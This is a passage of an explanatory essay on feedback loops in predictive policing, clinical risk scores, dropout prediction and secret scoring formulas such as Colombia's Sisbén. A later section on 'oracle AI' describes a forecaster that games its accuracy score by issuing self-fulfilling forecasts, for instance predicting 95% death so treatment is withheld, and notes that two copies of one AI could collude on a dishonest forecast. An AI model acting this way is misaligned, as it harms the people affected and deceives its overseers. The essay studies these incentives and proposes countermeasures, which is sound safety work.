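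In the urn model, if two districts have equal crime but start with 11 and 10 recorded crimes, each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. The first district's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. Its average is 52%, but about a third of the time it falls below 42% or above 63%. Crimes found early affect the result most, because each new record changes the shares more when there are few records.

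If crime rates differ, the urn model exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that when a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district will eventually get all the patrols, although its fair share would be 52%. This can take a very long time. If both records start at ten crimes and patrols find crimes at exactly the expected rates, the two records must reach a total of about 30,000 crimes before the second district gets even two-thirds of the patrols.

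Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when a system discards old crime records, as real systems do. PredPol's algorithm learns only from records from a limited period, so Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which each recorded crime had a 1% chance of being dropped every day. They used estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. The first area should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving nearly all of them.

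One correction for uneven patrols is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find before retraining the model. If one district gets 90% of the patrols and another gets 10%, the police discard 90% of the crimes found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. Suppose the districts have equal crime and each of 100 patrols finds one crime. The police would record 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second, and after the correction nine records would remain from each. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

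In the simulations, this correction brought patrols back to about the right shares. But it can't fix the example that started with 11 and 10, because a district with no patrols has no records to give more weight to. The police would need to send some patrols to every district. The correction also assumes that patrols find crimes equally easily everywhere, which may not be true.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. They compared these records with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have sent police back to these areas. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing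 at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would increase the number of crimes observed in targeted places by 20%, and fed these extra crimes back into the model. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places kept growing. As the news site The Markup (2021) points out, the study used no forecasts that police had acted on. Their argument does not depend on their map of drug use being right, according to the *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* of HRDAG, a human rights research group. Even if the police started with a representative sample of crimes, the sample would stop being representative once patrols began to find more crime in the places the algorithm chose.

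### When victims supply the data

PredPol replied that it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and HunchLab's makers said they relied on crimes reported by victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) addresses these replies. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not officers were patrolling the street that day, so victim reports depend much less than arrest records on where the police went. About 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

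Ensign and colleagues' formula shows how much reports from residents help. In the Oakland example, if these reports are accurate and count as much as crimes found by patrols, the first area ends up with about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. With patrol data alone, it got nearly all of them. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains, and their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm were less stable than the urn model. Still, the runaway loop is mainly a danger for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession.

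Deterrence also counteracts the feedback loop. A patrol that prevents two burglaries keeps two reports out of the record, so the next forecast will rate that street as safer and may send the patrol elsewhere. Officers also seem to find few crimes on some patrols. Akpinar and colleagues note that about 20,000 hot-spot patrols in the Pittsburgh trial led to four arrests. Simulations tend to omit deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), for example, models Baltimore without letting police presence affect the crime rate. The field trials measured crime but not how records from the patrols changed later forecasts.

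Reports from victims are also biased, because many victims never call the police. If two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60% in one and 30% in the other, the police will record 60 and 30. Police who follow a forecast based on these records will send twice as many patrols to the first district. This error doesn't grow over time, but it persists. Discarding crimes found by patrols won't correct it, because the missing reports were never in the data.

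Akpinar and colleagues simulated how differences in crime reporting could affect predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents there asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Unlike most such surveys, it has enough detail to compare districts within the city. The researchers generated crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones and gave the rest to a model similar to PredPol's. Its predicted hot spots moved away from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts with medium or high crime where victims reported more. The model had nearly ideal conditions, since the simulated crimes followed the pattern it was designed to find.

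It isn't obvious who loses from this in other cities, because American research cited by Akpinar and colleagues doesn't consistently find the lowest reporting rates in poor or Black neighbourhoods. In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. Reporting rates also vary widely by type of crime. Americans report about 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

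Residents can also change how much crime they report depending on how the police treat them. According to research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people are more willing to report a crime if they see the police as just and legitimate, and this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. If a forecast leads to months of aggressive stops in one neighbourhood, its residents may stop calling the police. Recorded crime would then fall, and the police could wrongly conclude that they had deterred crime. Polite patrols might instead increase reporting, which could make a successful programme look like a failure.

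To tell these apart, a city would need a regular survey of victims or another source of data that doesn't depend on calls to the police. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas and flags the ones that look unusual. An unusual record can show where to investigate but, according to the paper, not how many crimes are missing.

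### Chicago's list and focused deterrence

In 2013, Chicago's police piloted a list of 426 people whom a model had identified as most at risk of gun violence. Headquarters passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. The list included Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record. Lum and Isaac describe how a commander visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

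Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide trend did not change. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases.

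If detectives used the list to find suspects, the list led to some of the arrests it appeared to predict. Anyone who counted those arrests as evidence of involvement in shootings would conclude that the model had picked the right people. The arrests may still have been correct, since detectives who start with a good list may solve more cases. The listed people may also have been involved in more shootings than the comparison group, because the police did not choose the names at random and matching can miss differences between the groups. A court verdict or a victim's account would be a better measure of involvement than an arrest, though neither is fully independent of where detectives look.

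The people on the list had little opportunity to game it. Chicago refused to disclose which variables determined the scores, and nobody can undo a past arrest. A warning might have persuaded some of them to change their behaviour, but the evaluation found no sign that violence fell.

*Focused deterrence* starts from a similar idea, that a small number of people are involved in much of a city's serious violence. The police and their partners tell these people directly that they are at risk and explain what will happen if the violence continues. They also offer social services and community support. The R Street Institute cites a systematic review of two dozen evaluations, in which most programmes reduced violence, often substantially.

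Here, the people in charge want the prediction to turn out wrong. Telling someone about it is part of the intervention, and the offer of help gives him a way to act on the warning. A threat worsens the consequences of violence, while a job or a safe place to live makes the alternative more attractive. A secret list has neither effect unless the police visit the people on it.

Openness and help may not explain the contrast with Chicago, because focused deterrence programmes may also choose different people and work in cities with different kinds of violence. A direct test would randomly assign people on one list to either an ordinary police visit or the warning with an offer of help, then compare shootings in the two groups.

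From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to list likely offenders, including children. It used the list only to apply pressure, sending deputies to people's homes repeatedly, often at night. Former deputies said the aim was to make people's lives so unpleasant that they would move away or sue. Someone who moved away would have lowered the county's crime figures without necessarily committing fewer crimes. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, paid $105,000 to four people and agreed to end the programme permanently.

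### Use and law in 2026

Stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded in the United States, according to the R Street Institute. By 2016, Chicago's list had grown into a scoring system that gave more than 280,000 people a score high enough to attract police attention. The city shut it down in 2019, after its inspector general criticised the unreliable scores and the use of arrests that had never led to a conviction. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company later changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology firm, took over its clients and now sells forecasting as part of a wider set of products.

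Some police forces use *risk terrain modelling*, which predicts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and empty buildings. Patrols don't change where the bus stops are, so they don't affect these inputs the way they can affect a count of past crimes. But the model still learns from recorded crimes which features matter, and these records may be biased. The R Street Institute reports that crime fell in several cities that used the model's risk maps to decide where to act and what to do there, such as addressing the conditions that made a place risky.

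In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol started, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Elsewhere in the country, the main limit is often the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have a reasonable suspicion about a particular person before they stop him. Legal scholars worry that officers will treat a computer's flag as enough reason to stop someone they have not seen do anything wrong. A forecast that a block has a high risk of burglary is weak evidence about any one person walking through it.

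Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of facts linking a person to a crime. It also doesn't stop police from using an algorithm to decide which streets to patrol, because it applies only to predictions about individuals.

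## Scoring and retraining a forecaster whose warnings are acted on

When police patrol an area because of a burglary forecast and the patrols deter burglaries, the forecast looks too high. Hospitals that act on risk scores have the same problem. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Nurses give them fluids early, which halves the risk, so 20 of them have the fall instead of 40. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

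A model retrained on that record will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If nurses act only on risks above 30%, they will stop giving early fluids, and 40 of the next 100 patients will suffer the fall. The next retraining will raise the forecast back to 40%, and nurses will start giving early fluids again. The flu forecasts for schools swung back and forth in the same way, but in this case 20 more patients in every hundred are harmed each time the fluids stop.

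Both figures are correct, since the risk is 40% without fluids and 20% with them, and nurses deciding whether to give fluids need to know both. If only half the nurses act on the warnings, the recorded rate will be 30%, so the model can seem to get better or worse merely because the ward got busier. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models paired with the most effective treatments may look the least accurate, and that clinicians may then stop using them.

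### Pessimism that confirms itself

A forecast can also look more accurate because acting on it did harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model has learned from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who gained most from it.

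Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. When everyone got radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Under the new policy, the rates are 70% and 25%. The model's AUC, the measure of ranking used for New Mexico's fraud score, rises from 60% to 73%. An inspector who monitored only the AUC would therefore approve of the change, even though survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved.

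Retraining makes this worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. He and others like him don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model then estimates their chance at 0%. Some of them might have died even with ECMO. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about, but a hospital's records look the same in both cases.

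Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC reveals harm. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
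| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The early fluids belong in the bottom row of the table, where a falling AUC is a good sign. Hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, and the researchers recommend using the table only to work out afterwards whether a model that nobody tested properly did harm.

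Calibration is no more reliable as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it is useless for choosing treatments. If patients given a 40% risk still suffer the outcome 40% of the time, then either the model didn't change their treatment or the change made no difference.

### Recording what was done, and holding some people out

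The obvious fix is to predict the outcome under each possible action. The nurses would see "40% without fluids, 20% with them" and could act on the difference. These predictions would also stay valid when practice changes, because giving more patients fluids changes neither number.

To learn both numbers, the hospital has to record who got fluids, but that is not enough if nurses choose whom to treat. Suppose half of the 100 patients look ill and have a 60% risk, while the rest look well and have a 20% risk. Nurses give fluids only to those who look ill, which cuts their risk to 30%. The fall then occurs in 30% of the patients who got fluids and 20% of those who didn't, so a treatment that halves the risk appears to raise it. An analyst can correct for this only if the records include whatever the nurses saw. Data from randomised trials avoid the problem, but trials are expensive and seldom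 cover every treatment and type of patient.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which leaves less data to learn from. The paper also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, though the doctors may have had good reasons to expect those patients to do better.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes that the hospital hold out some patients at random. Staff never see these patients' scores and give them ordinary care, and the hospital retrains the model on them alone. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, even if nobody recorded what staff did for anyone else. The table shows how much worse held-out patients at 40% risk fare, assuming that none of them gets early fluids.

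| Patients held out | Extra patients harmed | 95% range for the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 21–59% |
| 100 | 20 | 30–50% |
| 400 | 80 | 35–45% |

With 25 patients in the holdout, the hospital can barely tell 40% from 20%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many patients, so at some point a larger holdout does more harm than the better forecasts prevent.

The ethical objection is that the patients held out get worse care for the benefit of others, often without having agreed to it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that more accurate scores may not be enough to justify this, particularly without informed consent. But the alternatives also harm patients. Without a holdout, a hospital can leave the model as it is until it no longer fits its patients, or retrain it on records that the model has distorted.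 If the hospital sees 1,000 such patients a year and retraining leads it to withdraw the fluids, 200 more of them are harmed that year, compared with 20 in a holdout of 100.

This reply is convincing when the hospital needs to update the model and has no better data. It is much weaker when a trial has already measured the treatment's effect, because the hospital can then estimate the untreated risk without leaving anyone untreated. According to the 2022 proposal, some outcomes are too serious for even one person to go without a score, and the hospital must then make do with a worse model. The proposal describes holdouts as easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay.

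Outside medicine, how easily a random holdout can be justified depends partly on whether the score brings help or a restriction. A person held out of a cash programme loses money, while a person held out of a quarantine keeps her freedom and the people she meets bear the risk. A claimant held out of fraud checks loses nothing, so these holdouts should be among the easiest to justify, provided that the agency can find out later whether the claims were honest.

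Holdouts keep a model's forecasts usable, but testing whether using the model helps anyone requires a different experiment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such a trial provides the best evidence, but point out that it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

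### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

A threshold sometimes makes a comparison possible without a planned experiment. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, such as test scores, absences and family income, and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk. Schools were meant to attend first to the high-risk group, about 11% of students.

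*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80, but its probabilities were far too pessimistic. For example, white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated roughly 80% of the time.

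Going by the study's estimates, help for the students the system flagged hardly explains that pessimism. The system labelled a student high-risk if her score, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students just below and just above that line were nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the line would show the label's effect. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that being labelled high-risk instead of moderate raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points (95% range −2 to 12), and that being labelled moderate instead of low raised it by about 2 points (−3 to 7).

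These ranges are compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit. They also apply only to students near the lines, and provide little evidence about those at the greatest risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did, so nobody can tell which kinds of help worked. About a third of districts didn't regularly log in to see the scores.

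Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and local incomes. Of the 11% of students rated most at risk, 61% graduated when the first model chose them and 68% when the second did. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping the students on either list produces the same number of extra graduates, roughly 350 a year in a grade of about 65,000.

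The conclusion depends on that assumption, since students at greater risk might gain more from help, or less. Targeting by school also overlooks struggling students at good schools, but it makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools would be a much more actionable way to improve graduation. In this case, better individual predictions may have helped very little.

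### Forecasters that gain from a predictable world

The Wisconsin models were fitted to past records and could not plan around their own influence. A person or capable AI that understands how its forecasts influence events might use that influence. This matters for the AI safety proposal called *oracle AI*, under which a powerful system would only answer questions about the future and never act by itself.

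Suppose doctors ask such a system about a group of seriously ill patients. If it forecasts a 50% risk of death, they treat the patients and half of them die. If it forecasts 95%, they withhold treatment and 95% die. Either forecast would come true. With the first, the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens to a patient. With the second, the expected squared error is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

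A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore does better by announcing 95%, which kills 45 more patients in every hundred.

The reason lies in how squared error works. If the forecast is p and the true probability, once people have reacted, is q, the expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. When the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can only reduce her own error, so she scores best by reporting what she believes. A rule with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. When the forecast can affect q, she can also improve her score by moving q towards 0 or 1.

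Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues analyse this incentive in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. But under the paper's formula for how readers react, the AI minimises its expected squared error by forecasting that a run is certain. The run then happens about 95% of the time, so the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

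They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For every such rule, people could react in a way that makes exactly one forecast come true while a different forecast scores better. The error is limited if people react weakly. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast p of a yes-or-no event misses the true probability by at most L × |p − ½|, where L is the most that the probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. The job centre's optimal model missed by exactly this maximum. With an L of 0.4 and a forecast of 75%, it was off by 0.4 × 0.25, or ten percentage points.

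For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can build a scoring rule that makes the remaining error as small as she likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that an expert might then stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. If several forecasts would come true, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them, even when another would be better for the people concerned. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

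Their alternative is to keep the score and change the training, fitting each forecast only to outcomes that have already happened. Training then doesn't reward the system for influencing outcomes. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the one the system reaches depends on where it started, so it isn't pushed towards predicting the bank run but could still end up doing so.

Ordinary retraining is of this kind, which is reassuring. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could return. A system might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a developer might try many systems and keep whichever does best. An agency could do the latter without advanced AI by running several models in different offices and keeping the one with the lowest error, which may be the one that made outcomes most predictable.

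### Asking what would happen under each response

Predicting the outcome under each action, which helped with retraining, also removes one way the forecaster can influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. If a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always works, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

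This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it lists. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without being ordered to, the forecast "many cases without distancing" may be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people react, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds.

The forecaster can still influence which response people choose. Suppose a job centre can offer a client course A, which gives her a 50% chance of finding work, or course B, which gives her 25%, and it picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the centre picks A and his expected squared error is 0.25. If he instead gives A a 20% chance, the centre picks B and his expected error falls to about 0.19. His false forecast for A goes undetected because the client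 never takes that course.

Boeken and colleagues discuss several fixes. The centre could reward the forecaster when clients find work, which gives him a reason to steer them to A, but not to state A's chances correctly. If the centre knows that the courses differ by at least a certain amount, it can add an accuracy bonus small enough that he has no reason to steer clients to the worse course to earn it. Another method subtracts an estimate of q(1 − q) from the error, so that the forecaster gains nothing from easy cases. This requires at least two comparable clients on each course that the centre uses. The centre could also choose courses at random with known probabilities, but then it would knowingly give some clients the worse course. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a model where the user can also audit.

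Hudson's solution makes forecasters compete. Each one's score is her own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so an easy case gives no one an advantage. The centre uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each course. If one forecaster gives A only 20% and her rival honestly says 50%, the centre still picks A. Her expected error is 0.34, compared with his 0.25, so she loses by 0.09. If she overstates B's chances instead, the centre may pick B, and the client's result will count against her. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum scoring can guarantee that the centre picks the best course and receives an honest forecast for it.

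The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and will expose a rival's dishonest forecast when it can. Two copies of one AI that gave the same dishonest forecast would both score zero, as if both had been honest, though either could score higher by changing its forecast. In Hudson's simulations, with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition made forecasts more accurate and improved decisions, even when the competitors made somewhat different predictions. Systems trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the user chose and less accurate about the rest. Hudson hasn't yet tested the method on real data.

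### Accuracy, calibration or good outcomes

In the earlier example of seriously ill patients, forecasts of 50% and 95% would both come true. A forecaster who wants the lowest error announces 95%, one who wants fewer deaths announces 50%, and one who wants only to be calibrated has no reason to prefer either. These three aims often agree, as when early fluids make a fall in blood pressure both rarer and easier to predict, but this isn't guaranteed.

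Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo argued in 2023 that designers should make their aim explicit in the loss function. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* explains that a designer can penalise either the gap between forecast and outcome or bad outcomes themselves. Under the second option, a school's model scores better if more students graduate. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a person's features and on one of a limited set of decisions, Kim and Perdomo showed how to compute models that are performatively optimal for the chosen loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that schools intend their predictions to change outcomes, whereas scoring for accuracy treats that effect as a nuisance.

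A forecaster paid only for outcomes, such as each student who graduates, has a reason to call every student high-risk in the hope that they all get help. If tutoring is scarce, schools then can't tell who needs it most. It is better to ask the forecaster for honest predictions of what would happen under each possible response, and to put the aims into the rule that turns predictions into decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a related argument that staff may ignore a prediction if they disagree with the preferences built into it.

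The forecaster and the company that supplies it shouldn't set those aims, because both look good when the error is low. The public body that orders the quarantine or pays for the tutoring is better placed, since it answers for the results and can weigh them against other uses of the money. It should also consult the people the scores affect, because the choice of aims determines which of them get help. In Wisconsin, among students with the same real chance of graduating, White students had lower scores than non-White students, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached White students first, even though the scores were closer to the true probabilities for non-White students.

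## Whether to keep the scoring rule secret

A public body that consults people about a scoring rule has to tell them something about it. Many agencies refuse to disclose anything because they expect people to game the rule. People can't tailor their behavior to a rule they don't know, and secrecy can even spare honest applicants some expense.

In the lender's example, applicants rated 5 or above out of 10 would repay. If the lender publishes her rule, she has to set the threshold at 7 because applicants game it, which places some burden on qualified applicants. If she hides the rule and nobody reacts, she can set the threshold at 5, make no mistakes and burden nobody. The table shows the share of applicants who get the wrong decision.

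| Threshold | Published | Hidden, nobody reacts | Hidden, applicants assume it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Secrecy helps only if the lender chooses the lower threshold and applicants don't change their ratings. If applicants guess the threshold correctly, the lender gains nothing by hiding it. The Kenyan experiment gives some support for secrecy, since showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. However, those who had to guess the rule had less than a week to learn.

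### A poverty formula in the hands of local officials

Colombia has scored households since 1994 with a system called Sisbén. Interviewers ask about a family's home, utilities, schooling and members, and a formula converts the answers into a score. In the first version, scores ran from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality did the interviews and processed the answers.

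Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, used records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003, to count how many people had each score. Poverty doesn't change suddenly at the threshold of 47, so about as many people should score just above it as just below it, and at first they did. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

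Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the cluster of scores just below 47. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and their scores don't cluster there. A recession in 1999 may have made people poorer, but the researchers found no jump at 47 when they applied the formula to a 2003 national household survey, which gave people no reason to lie. Municipalities had not switched to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods either.

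Some families probably lied, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children. But much of the evidence points to officials. In one municipality, the records showed interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and data entered by the same person. Families could hardly have arranged this. The jump at 47 would not have revealed it, because 31 is far below the threshold.

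The motive was probably to win votes. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. The jump was also slightly smaller where more people read newspapers. Before officials had the formula, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later manipulation corrupt.

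"Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility" estimates that about three million people in Colombia had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. This rough estimate covers the whole period from 1994 to 2003, so the release of the formula may not explain all the changes. Some who benefited may also have needed the help.

The episode is good evidence that people can exploit a known formula, but weaker evidence for hiding one from the public. The officials who misused the formula also controlled the data, so hiding it from applicants would not have stopped them. Camacho and Conover needed the formula to check the recorded scores. When they recalculated the scores from the answers, most matched, which showed that people had mainly falsified answers rather than final scores.

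### What Colombia has disclosed since

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities, but households could still misreport. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) estimate that close to a fifth of the people with subsidised health insurance were ineligible and got it by answering strategically, and that better-off households gained most. Camacho and Conover note that an earlier version of this study used data from the second Sisbén, whose formula was secret. Like the Indonesians who denied owning televisions, these households could tell without the exact formula that it helped to look poor.

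For the fourth version, the national planning department added a prediction of how much income a person could earn. Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, asked which variables the prediction used and why. According to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), the department replied that disclosure might lead to fraudulent changes in the data and so endanger the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability". The department also planned to compare people's answers with at least 34 public and private databases, which would make many lies easier to detect even if everyone knew the formula.

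*Algorithmic transparency*, by the law firm OlarteMoure, describes a ruling of 26 February 2025 in which Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the disclosure of the source code of CoronApp, a pandemic app. The court also ordered minimum transparency standards for automated decisions by the state. It distinguished complete transparency, which means knowing all of a system's rules, from meaningful transparency, which means knowing enough to assess the system.

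The country's inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) issued the standards that September in *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that a public body can answer a request for source code with either the code or an explanation of it. In its *Comentarios* (2025) on a draft, Karisma objected that the directive had no means of enforcement. The Sisbén formula was still confidential at the time.

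In July 2026, Colombia began moving from Sisbén to an income register that combines data from 47 public bodies, as Trujillo Velásquez (2026) reports in *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*. Checking records should protect against false answers better than keeping the formula secret. But 47% of workers had informal jobs in 2019, according to official figures cited by Lopez, and these records can easily miss cash earnings.

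### When hiding the rule causes the errors

In 2021, Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues defined the *price of opacity* as a rule's error when it is hidden minus its error when it is published. If the price is positive, secrecy makes decisions less accurate. At a threshold of 7, the lender's price of opacity is 20 percentage points, because qualified applicants who start between 5 and 7 don't know they need to raise their ratings. At a threshold of 5, the price is −20 points if nobody reacts to the hidden rule and zero if everyone guesses it. A lender who has raised her threshold to guard against gaming therefore has a reason to publish it.

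Ghalme and colleagues assumed that people learn about a hidden rule from past applicants' features and the decisions they received. Under this assumption, they proved that hiding the rule can increase prediction error, but not that it always does.

People may also prepare for a rule that the decision-maker has stopped using. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) gives the example of universities that publish past cut-offs. In the paper's model, a decision-maker judges people one at a time and revises her rule as she learns from her mistakes. If she hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of all the earlier ones, in which each rule gets γ times the weight of the next.

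Shao and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is about k, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical. These are worst-case results, and they assume that people know every past rule, that the decision-maker's learning method uses no randomness, and that some available rule would make no mistakes once people had responded to it.

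The factor of k can also arise with a published rule if people who have no chance of qualifying change their features anyway. If the decision-maker knew the perfect rule and used it from the start, she would make no mistakes whether or not she hid it. In this model, secrecy adds mistakes while the rule keeps changing, so the result is most relevant to agencies that often retrain a hidden model.

A decision-maker can also reveal part of a rule. An employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, or a lender might say that she ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, model this as a true statement that narrows the possible rules. They show that such a statement can help qualified people pass while leaving unqualified people too uncertain to make the effort.

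Suppose the lender's head office has set the threshold at 6, but applicants think it is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each point still costs 0.5 and a loan is worth 1.

- If the lender says nothing, an applicant who starts between 4 and 6 can raise her chance of a loan by a quarter by climbing to 6. She will spend at most 0.25 on this, which buys half a point. Only people who start above 5.5 get loans, and the lender wrongly refuses 5% of all applicants.
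- If the lender says that the threshold is either 4 or 6, climbing to 6 raises the applicant's chance by half, so she will climb up to one point. Everyone who starts above 5 gets a loan and nobody below 5 does.
- If the lender says that the threshold is 6, everyone who starts above 4 gets a loan, and 10% of all applicants get one that they won't repay.

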